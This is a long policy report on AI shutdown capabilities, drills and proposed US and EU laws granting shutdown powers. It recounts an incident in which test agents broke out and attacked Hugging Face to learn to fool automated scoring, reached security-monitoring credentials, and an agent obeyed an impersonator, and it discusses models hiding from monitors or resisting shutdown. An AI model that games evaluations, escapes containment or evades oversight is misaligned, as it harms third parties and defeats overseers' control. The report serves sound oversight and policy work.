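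Stopping that one test might only have postponed the break-in, though. OpenAI paused its tests in early July and fixed the weakness it had found, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests restarted. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests paused until it understood what the agents were doing.

Stopping every copy of a model can take days. OpenAI controlled the model and had no customers to consider, but it didn't find the last known copy, a checkpoint, until 29 July, ten days after its first action. It moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, where investigators could still study them. METR and Redwood Research also received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. The records indicated that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scoring, rather than to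 steal the answers as many had assumed.

In June, staff could let the test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its incident response. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

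OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole category of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to define more clearly who can order a pause and who can approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute targets start only when the monitoring detects something, so they don't limit how long an unfamiliar kind of incident could go undetected.

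### What a drill would have to test

A shutdown drill should time detection, decision and execution separately. If engineers only press the switch and watch the model stop, they have tested the part that took the least time in the hospital example. A fuller drill would answer these questions:

- Does the monitoring notice a staged incident that the people on duty were not told about?
- Can the person who answers the alert at 3 a.m. order a shutdown, and will they do it?
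- Does the order reach every cloud provider, partner and internal team?
- Can somebody outside the team that stopped the model confirm that no copy is still running?
- Do customers' replacement systems work, and what happens to tasks that agents had already started?
- Have staff saved the evidence, and do they know who must approve a restart?

A tabletop discussion can test who has authority to act, but not whether the technology works. A live test can check the technology, but it interrupts service for customers. A developer could limit the disruption by shutting down the model in one region, or by practising on a model it is about to retire.

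Practice may also make people quicker to act. In February 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, as Perez recounts. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked.

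Experts widely recommend drills for AI incidents. RAND researchers call for regular exercises, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes including cloud companies and government agencies in them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current practice as fragmented and "sometimes improvised", and calls for standard plans that developers have tested in operation.

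There is less evidence that developers hold such drills. Anthropic promised in its safety framework to run exercises for emergencies, including those that require it to pause training or restrict access to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for this part of the framework, partly because Anthropic wrote that it "will develop" the procedures and did not describe any existing ones.

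### Whether the switch is itself a target

A system that can shut down a widely used model is attractive to attackers. A criminal could trigger it and demand a ransom, or a hostile state could use it to cut off thousands of businesses during a crisis. An attacker could also secretly disable the system so that it fails when the developer needs it.

Attackers have already targeted industrial safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The monitoring that a shutdown relies on is vulnerable too. Axios reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

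An attacker may be able to trigger a shutdown without breaking in. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. Any system that accepts stop orders therefore needs to check who is sending them, and a drill should include a fake order.

One defence is to require several people to authorise a shutdown, so that one stolen password or disloyal employee isn't enough to trigger it, but this slows the decision. Suppose each authorised person has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the others. If the company needs two particular people, the chance that both answer in time is 64%. If any two out of three will do, the chance of getting enough answers rises to 90%, and with any two out of five it is 99%.

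A well-designed rule can therefore be both safer and more reliable than trusting one person. The calculation is optimistic because it treats each person's availability as independent, when they may all be asleep or an attack may have taken down the company's phones. Each extra person with authority also gives an attacker someone else to deceive.

The number of approvals a shutdown order needs could depend on how much harm a false order would do. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to pause work, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way. One employee might be able to pause an internal test, while ending all inference would require two people and destroying the weights would require more than two. Restarting a model should be harder than pausing it, because an attacker might want to undo a shutdown.

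Protecting a switch against misuse can also make it harder to use in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator.

The objection is strongest against a single switch that controls many companies' models, or one that gives outsiders a new way into a developer's systems. It is weaker against a switch that each developer keeps for its own models. A company that hosts a model already has administrators who can update it, restrict it or take it offline, and attackers can target their accounts whether or not a law requires a shutdown capability. Separate controls for each cloud provider would reduce the damage from one stolen account, but engineers would have more controls to operate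 in an emergency.

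## Requirements to keep a shutdown capability

No US law yet requires frontier developers to be able to shut down their models. Legislators have proposed this duty twice. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, California's SB 1047 of 2024, and Congress has not passed the second, the federal AI Kill Switch Act of 2026. Between the two bills, California considered requiring developers only to state whether they could shut a model down, but left that requirement out of the law it enacted.

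### The duty in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, to the extent that the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A company that had built its model into a search engine and an email assistant would therefore have needed a way to stop it in both.

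The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a duty to keep a shutdown capability could have come too late if it started only at release.

The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets. The bill left the choice of conditions to the developer, so one company might have listed any theft of its weights, and another only events so extreme that they would probably never happen. Each would have had to follow its own protocol as written. In a lawsuit, a court could have considered whether a company's protocol was worse than those of developers with similar models.

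The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, notes that the bill did not prescribe how to perform a shutdown, so developers could choose their own method. When shutting down a model, a developer only had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would also have required companies that ran very large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cluster operator could have shut down the machines even if the developer refused to act or had lost access to its own systems.

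From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement describing how the company had verified its compliance. But California could have fined a developer only if its violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or about $14 million for a model that cost $139 million to train. If an auditor had found that a developer had no working switch but nobody had been hurt or endangered, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to build one.

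### The objection from open-weight developers

Early drafts of SB 1047 left some doubt about whether the shutdown duty extended to copies of a model held by other people. Open-weight developers objected that they could not comply. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended the bill so that the duty covered only models under the developer's control.

Criticism continued in August 2024, when the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that a kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models, because they would fear that the developer might delete the program they depended on. Under the final wording, that fear would have been largely unfounded, since a developer could not have deleted weights that somebody had already downloaded and would have had no duty to try. Programmers who build on a hosted model do face this risk, but they face it even without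 a law, because the developer can withdraw the model at any time.

Under this limit, however, a company could have published its weights and still complied fully by keeping a switch for the copies on its own servers, while thousands of other copies ran elsewhere. SB 1047 addressed this gap through its other duties. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and it required developers to consider in their tests what others might do by modifying the model. These rules were probably a greater burden for open-weight developers than the switch, because a company that cannot recall a model has to be confident about it before release.

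The shutdown duty was still in the bill when the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Newsom did not single it out in his veto message. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The second objection is a weaker argument against a shutdown duty than against some other rules, because the same hosted model may be drafting emails for one customer and helping another to run a power grid, and the developer needs to be able to stop it in either case.

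### California's retreat to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to recommend a different approach. Its June 2025 report focused on transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took the same approach.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment that would have required safety protocols to cover shutdown. In describing how it would respond to a critical safety incident, a developer would have had to state whether it could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models" that it owned and controlled, whom it would notify, and how quickly it would act. A developer without this shutdown capability could have complied by saying so. The amendment exempted models that a developer no longer controlled.

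Even a "no" would have been useful, since customers, journalists and legislators could have asked the company why. But the disclosure was left out of the final version of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Act requires a large developer to describe its approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but the description does not have to mention shutdown, notification or timing.

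The enacted law is stronger in another respect, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company promises a shutdown capability or a yearly drill in its framework, California can enforce that promise. The company can remove the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If a developer promises nothing about shutdown, California has nothing to enforce, so the law may discourage more specific promises.

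### The capability duty in the AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9917, returns to a real duty. It would not bind companies directly, though. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and would have to do so again every year. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four things that the rules must require a company to be able to do:

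- stop inference of the model
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut the system down

The power to suspend accounts is the most useful against misuse, and it covers users who may be breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Blocking a "pattern of use" goes further than blocking named accounts. If attackers kept opening new accounts to send the same kind of hacking request, the company would need a way to block the requests themselves.

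Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not list halting a training run. It also doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown could be read to include the surrounding software, such as the programs an AI agent uses to send emails or move money. The rules would have to settle this.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. These measures closely follow the restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in *Deployment Corrections*, from slowing the model to shutting it down or moving customers to an earlier version. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider throttling, so the final rules could leave it out.

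Ninety days is very little time for CISA to issue a binding rule. Congress gave the agency two years just to propose rules under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might receive the binding rule three months before the guidance on how to follow it.

The federal bill could also cause a problem for open-weight models because, unlike SB 1047, it does not limit the duty to models that the developer controls. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available, and could probably exclude open-weight models that way. If the rules did cover them, their developers would face the impossible task that Wiener's amendment removed from SB 1047.

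### Incident reports and penalties

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. A report after 15 days helps the government learn from an incident, but usually comes too late to help stop it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and by then it had shut down the last known copy of the main model.

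It is unclear whether the company would have had to report that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only technology offered to others. The attack began inside a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A regulator could answer that the test ended, for legal purposes, once the agents left the controlled environment. According to Roll Call, the agents also used one of OpenAI's GPT models, which may have been covered. The sponsors introduced the bill in response to this incident, so it is odd that its application depends on such arguments.

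Most of the definition concerns models that behave in ways nobody intended, such as by hiding their actions from monitoring or interfering with a shutdown. It covers misuse less clearly. A jailbroken model that helped somebody kill ten people might count, because its developer did not intend that conduct. But if a company discovered a criminal group using its model before any serious harm occurred, it would probably have no duty to report it under this bill.

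The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the ordinary duties, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that just met the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, less than the maximum daily fine. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about 1.5% of a day's revenue. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith and whether it had reported the violation itself.

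A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a developer that tests its shutdown switch and repairs any fault it finds. But a developer that never tests its switch would not discover the fault, so the 30-day period would not start. Read literally, the exception might even protect a company whose untested switch first failed in an emergency.

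The bill does not provide for routine audits of the switch. The Secretary could investigate and demand documents at any time, but would have to verify compliance only after issuing an emergency order. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn whether a developer's switch worked.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

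The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its listed supporters are mostly groups that campaign on AI risk, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, The Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill but said more was needed to address the risk of human extinction. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Their announcement does not include the question's wording, and people may support an off switch without considering the consequences of using one.

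Few opponents have identified themselves. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticise such proposals because it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when its use would be justified. The question of what it would stop directly affects the duty to keep a shutdown capability, since engineers cannot build a switch without knowing what it must stop. The questions of who would use it and when concern the power to order a shutdown, and a company could maintain a switch for its own use while Congress continued to debate them.

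The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, though Lieu had argued since the summer that it could not wait. In August he told CNBC that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### What developers promise voluntarily

Without a law, the main commitments are in developers' own safety frameworks. Most promise to stop building a model or hold back its release, in line with what companies agreed at the Seoul summit. That is different from promising that engineers can stop a model that is already running.

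The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches "critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. This version also addresses the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. Google DeepMind treats this as a danger to look for and reduce, but does not promise to shut a model down within any particular time.

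The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework made the strongest commitments. If the company could not adequately protect a model, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, and in a severe security failure it would delete the weights. The company also promised to run the emergency exercises that outside reviewers later gave half marks. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own while competitors continued.

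None of these versions committed the company to a shutdown process it had tested from receiving the first alert to stopping the last copy. OpenAI's 30-minute targets, adopted after the Hugging Face incident, are closer to a measurable standard, but they set no limit on how long it may take to find and stop every copy.

### A working mandate in financial trading

Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have had to keep a "kill functionality" since January 2018. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must test its continuity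 plans every year. Cancelling orders is simpler than stopping an AI model, because each order sits on a known exchange that can confirm the cancellation. It does not reverse completed trades. Even so, the regulation shows that a legislature can specify exactly what a switch must stop and require yearly testing without dictating the engineering.

### What the AI bills leave open

The AI bills are less specific, as this comparison shows.

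| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 amendment | SB 53 (in force) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer be able to shut down? | Yes, before training | No, but it must state whether it can | No | Yes, under CISA's rules |
| Must it publish when it would do so? | Yes | Only its steps for responding to incidents | Only its approach to incidents | No |
| Routine outside audit | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
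| Maximum time to stop | None, only "promptly" | None, only "promptly" | None | None |
| Required drill | None | None | None | None |

Without a time limit, "promptly" could mean very different things. OpenAI needed ten days from its first action to find and stop the last known copy of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A company could call that prompt, given how many internal copies it had to trace, and a regulator would have no specific limit to cite in response. A single limit might be a mistake, since an abrupt stop can harm customers who depend on the model. CISA could avoid this by setting separate limits for different actions, such as minutes for suspending an account and hours for stopping all hosted copies.

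The bills also leave each developer to decide which employees may order a shutdown and who must approve a restart. SB 1047's auditors might have asked about both and wanted to see a test, but the bill did not require a test. CISA's annual rules could fill these gaps if Congress passes the federal bill. Otherwise, a company could comply without ever testing its shutdown capability.

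## Government powers to order a shutdown

Officials need legal authority to order a company to stop its model, even when the company is technically able to. A country can have a law authorizing such orders without having developers able to carry them out, and vice versa.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has this gap. The U.S. House text would require a company to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law. But the Secretary could order the company to act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. If Homeland Security warned a company that a customer was preparing to attack hospital computers, the bill would not require the company to suspend the account.

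In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although no statute set out when a model is dangerous enough to stop. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as Lawfare explains. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

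### Four designs compared

Both House bills and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices would create such a standard. The European Union already has one.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (H.R. 9925) | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Not introduced | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
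| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Notice before the order | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | Commerce must first file a court case | Usually at least ten working days to comment |
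| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days at first | No fixed limit |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a court within 60 days | Hearing at Commerce, then a court once the order is final | A judge decides before any shutdown | EU courts |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation | Left open in the draft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

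The daily fines are small for the largest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a $20 million fine is about 15% of a day's revenue and a $10 million fine is about 7%. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which H.R. 9917's fines would reach after 75 days at $20 million a day.

A company might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to withdraw its main product. Both House bills have a further remedy. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could face up to ten years in prison.

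### Homeland Security's power under H.R. 9917

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require anything from suspending one account to shutting down the model.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would have to check this itself, for instance by inspecting the company's premises. Such a check might find copies that the company had missed, as OpenAI at first missed some after the Hugging Face attack.

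A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first.

The bill has no procedure for ending an order. A company that finishes repairing its model on day 70, after both deadlines have passed, has no formal way to request permission to restart. The Secretary could still lift the order voluntarily, but would not have to state what repairs would be enough.

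### Whether H.R. 9917 reaches misuse

The bill counts four kinds of event as covered incidents: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment by the model from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss-of-control scenario, and conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill doesn't mention deliberate misuse by a customer, so whether that is covered depends on how a court would read the quoted phrase.

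If a criminal group jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it as an agent to disable hospital computers, causing ten deaths, this is a covered incident on a broad reading. The developer did not intend the conduct, and the word "or" suggests that it is enough for either the developer or the operator not to have intended it.

On a narrow reading, the criminals were operating the model, and it did what its operator intended. The bill does not define "operator", but it requires companies to notify "each operator or user" of an order, which suggests that an ordinary customer is a user and not an operator. This favours the broad reading, at least when criminals only open an account. The argument is weaker if they run their own software business on top of the model, because they would then look much more like an operator.

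The definition fits an agent that carries out an attack better than a chatbot that helps plan one. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen and someone later releases one, a court might decide that the person, rather than the model's "conduct", caused the deaths.

Even the broad reading allows an order only after ten people have died or the damage has reached $100 million. The Secretary might avoid these thresholds by relying on the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which has no minimum harm. It covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, including by disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. Read literally, this includes a jailbroken agent attacking a hospital. But most of the bill's examples concern models that disobey the people running them, and a court could reasonably decide that a model under criminals' control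 does not meet the definition.

A shutdown would do the most good in the early stages of misuse, but H.R. 9917 is a doubtful basis for ordering one then. Congress could remove the doubt by adding deliberate misuse to the list of covered incidents.

### Whether H.R. 9917 would have covered the Hugging Face attack

It is unclear whether the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack, or whether OpenAI would have had to report it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws.

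The case for excluding the attack is that the agents were still trying to score well on the test when they broke into Hugging Face. The phrase "other structured testing" must also mean something different from red-teaming, and could include tests without a controlled environment. In that case, a test would still count as a test after its containment failed.

The opposing argument is that OpenAI structured the test inside its own systems, and the break-in to Hugging Face's servers was never part of it. If the exclusion covered everything an agent did after escaping, it would exempt the containment failures that most worry the bill's sponsors. The narrower reading fits the bill's purpose better, though a developer's lawyers could still dispute it based on the wording.

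The definition of a "covered entity" limits the duties to technology offered to third parties. It covers a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns enough revenue from it. The natural reading is that this applies to each technology separately, so a developer would have no duties for a model it had not released.

A broader reading relies on the separate definition of "covered technology", which requires only that the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million. Under this reading, OpenAI would be a covered entity because of its commercial models, and the Secretary could also order it to stop an unreleased model. If one of the models behind the attack was already on sale, as Roll Call's report suggests, the government would have an easier case for stopping that model, but not the unreleased one.

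An order would apply to the unreleased model only if a court took the broader view of both limits. The sponsors could remove the doubt by covering internal use and stating that a test ends when a model leaves its controlled environment.

### Commerce orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary of Commerce to act before anyone is hurt. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of these:

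- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as theft or extortion, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The item on weapons clearly covers misuse, so it avoids the ambiguity in H.R. 9917. A customer who used a model to help design a pathogen could trigger a shutdown order before producing the pathogen. But the harm must come from a single incident, so a series of frauds that took $2 billion from thousands of victims would probably not qualify.

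The power extends to a developer's internal use, and section 8 has no exemption for tests. After the Hugging Face attack, the Secretary could have considered ordering OpenAI to stop its agents. The break-in alone might not have met the threshold, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that the agents could soon do something much worse.

Section 8 would not apply to models below the bill's computing threshold, no matter how dangerous they turned out to be. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

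The Secretary could issue a narrow order that blocks certain users or purposes, or that allows a model to run only with specified safeguards. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, which could include a cloud company, but probably not someone who had independently downloaded the weights.

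If both sides used all the time available, the process would run as follows:

- Day 0: A provisional order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer.
- Day 10: This is the last day for the developer to request a hearing.
- Day 40: The Secretary must have decided the outcome of the hearing.
- Day 45: The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
- Day 135: The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it, which requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

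The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. But if the Secretary never ruled on the hearing, the department could not issue a final order and the provisional one would lapse, ending the shutdown. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, a shutdown would stay in place if officials did not act.

Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. A developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days.

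At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This burden of proof is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Under section 8, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a court ever reviewing whether the evidence was sufficient. A model that earns $25 billion a year would lose about $3.1 billion in revenue over that period, and section 8 provides no compensation. H.R. 9917 treats developers better on judicial review, since they could go to court on the first day.

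Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though an administration might do so anyway and give a different reason. The clause could conflict with H.R. 9917 if Congress passed both bills. Homeland Security might still be able to respond to a past incident, but not if its real reason was to prevent a future catastrophe.

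### Anthropic's draft and the courts

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it also asked for rules designed to prevent government overreach. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the power would apply to models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and that fines would rise for repeated violations.

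Anthropic later turned these ideas into a 37-page draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. The bill never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, has since confirmed that Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices.

To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The threshold is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

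The main difference is that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who assess the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would also have to consider how a shutdown would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

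A judge without technical training might then have to weigh conflicting expert evidence about a jailbreak while criminals were using it. But the government would have to produce its evidence before a shutdown cost a company billions of dollars.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's defence. Cimino wrote that courts should be able to act as quickly as they do on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and accepted that the standard must not be impossible for the government to meet. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. This lets a judge approve an emergency stop before hearing the argument, which is closer to what the draft's critics want.

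Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls, so the court requirement would protect developers only when officials chose to use the new law. An administration that expected to lose in court could send an export-control letter instead. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this.

Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act does not go this far, since its limits on state law concern transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise this part of the draft. Cimino said states should keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models, but did not say they should be able to order a shutdown.

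### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with such a request. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

The Commission has to show only that the measure is necessary and appropriate, not that a catastrophe is imminent. It could act if a company failed to carry out its legal duties, or if an evaluation raised serious concerns about the model. Before requesting a measure, it can open a formal dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. For example, a company might be able to keep its model on sale by promising to strengthen its safeguards against hacking.

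Companies normally have at least ten working days to comment on a proposed measure, but the Commission can skip this step when the matter is urgent. Companies can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, although filing a case does not automatically suspend it. The law sets no expiry date for a restriction.

The EU's computing threshold is lower, so this power can cover models that the FRONTIER Act would not. But it applies only to the EU market. A developer could comply by cutting off European users while the model kept running for everyone else, including an attacker outside the EU targeting a European hospital.

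The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission would therefore have had difficulty using Article 93 against the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, though it could restrict a released model that behaved the same way.

### The debate over who should decide

Supporters of strong government powers argue that officials may have very little time. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an essay the campaign group ControlAI wrote before the House bills, describes an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's model. It might take the engineer hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A regulator might also need to stop several companies' models at once. ControlAI wants governments to prepare for this by holding a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI every six months.

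Rep. Ted Lieu makes a similar argument for H.R. 9917. In Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), he says the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His case is strongest when a developer does not want to act, perhaps because it doubts the warning or fears that its customers will move to a competitor if it alone stops.

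An order under H.R. 9917 takes effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend it. But the Secretary can issue one only after a covered incident, and only to the company involved. If a new jailbreak worked on five companies' models but criminals had so far caused serious harm with only one, the bill would give the Secretary no clear power over the other four companies. The FRONTIER Act would serve ControlAI's purpose better because Commerce could issue a provisional order to each company before the harm occurred.

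H.R. 9917 settles who would use a kill switch, one of the questions that Klaassen and Frazier raise. It is much less clear about when, because the meaning of a covered incident is uncertain. Besides the doubts about misuse and testing, a model's concealment of any "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system would count, with no minimum harm. A false report from an agent to such a system that it had completed a routine check might qualify. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown over a trivial false report.

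The FRONTIER Act is more specific. A final order would have to give the factual basis for the finding, name the models and describe the dangerous circumstances. But the bill does not state how likely a catastrophe must be to justify an order. Officials might disagree about whether a 1% chance of a thousand deaths is enough, and a company could not know beforehand which view would prevail.

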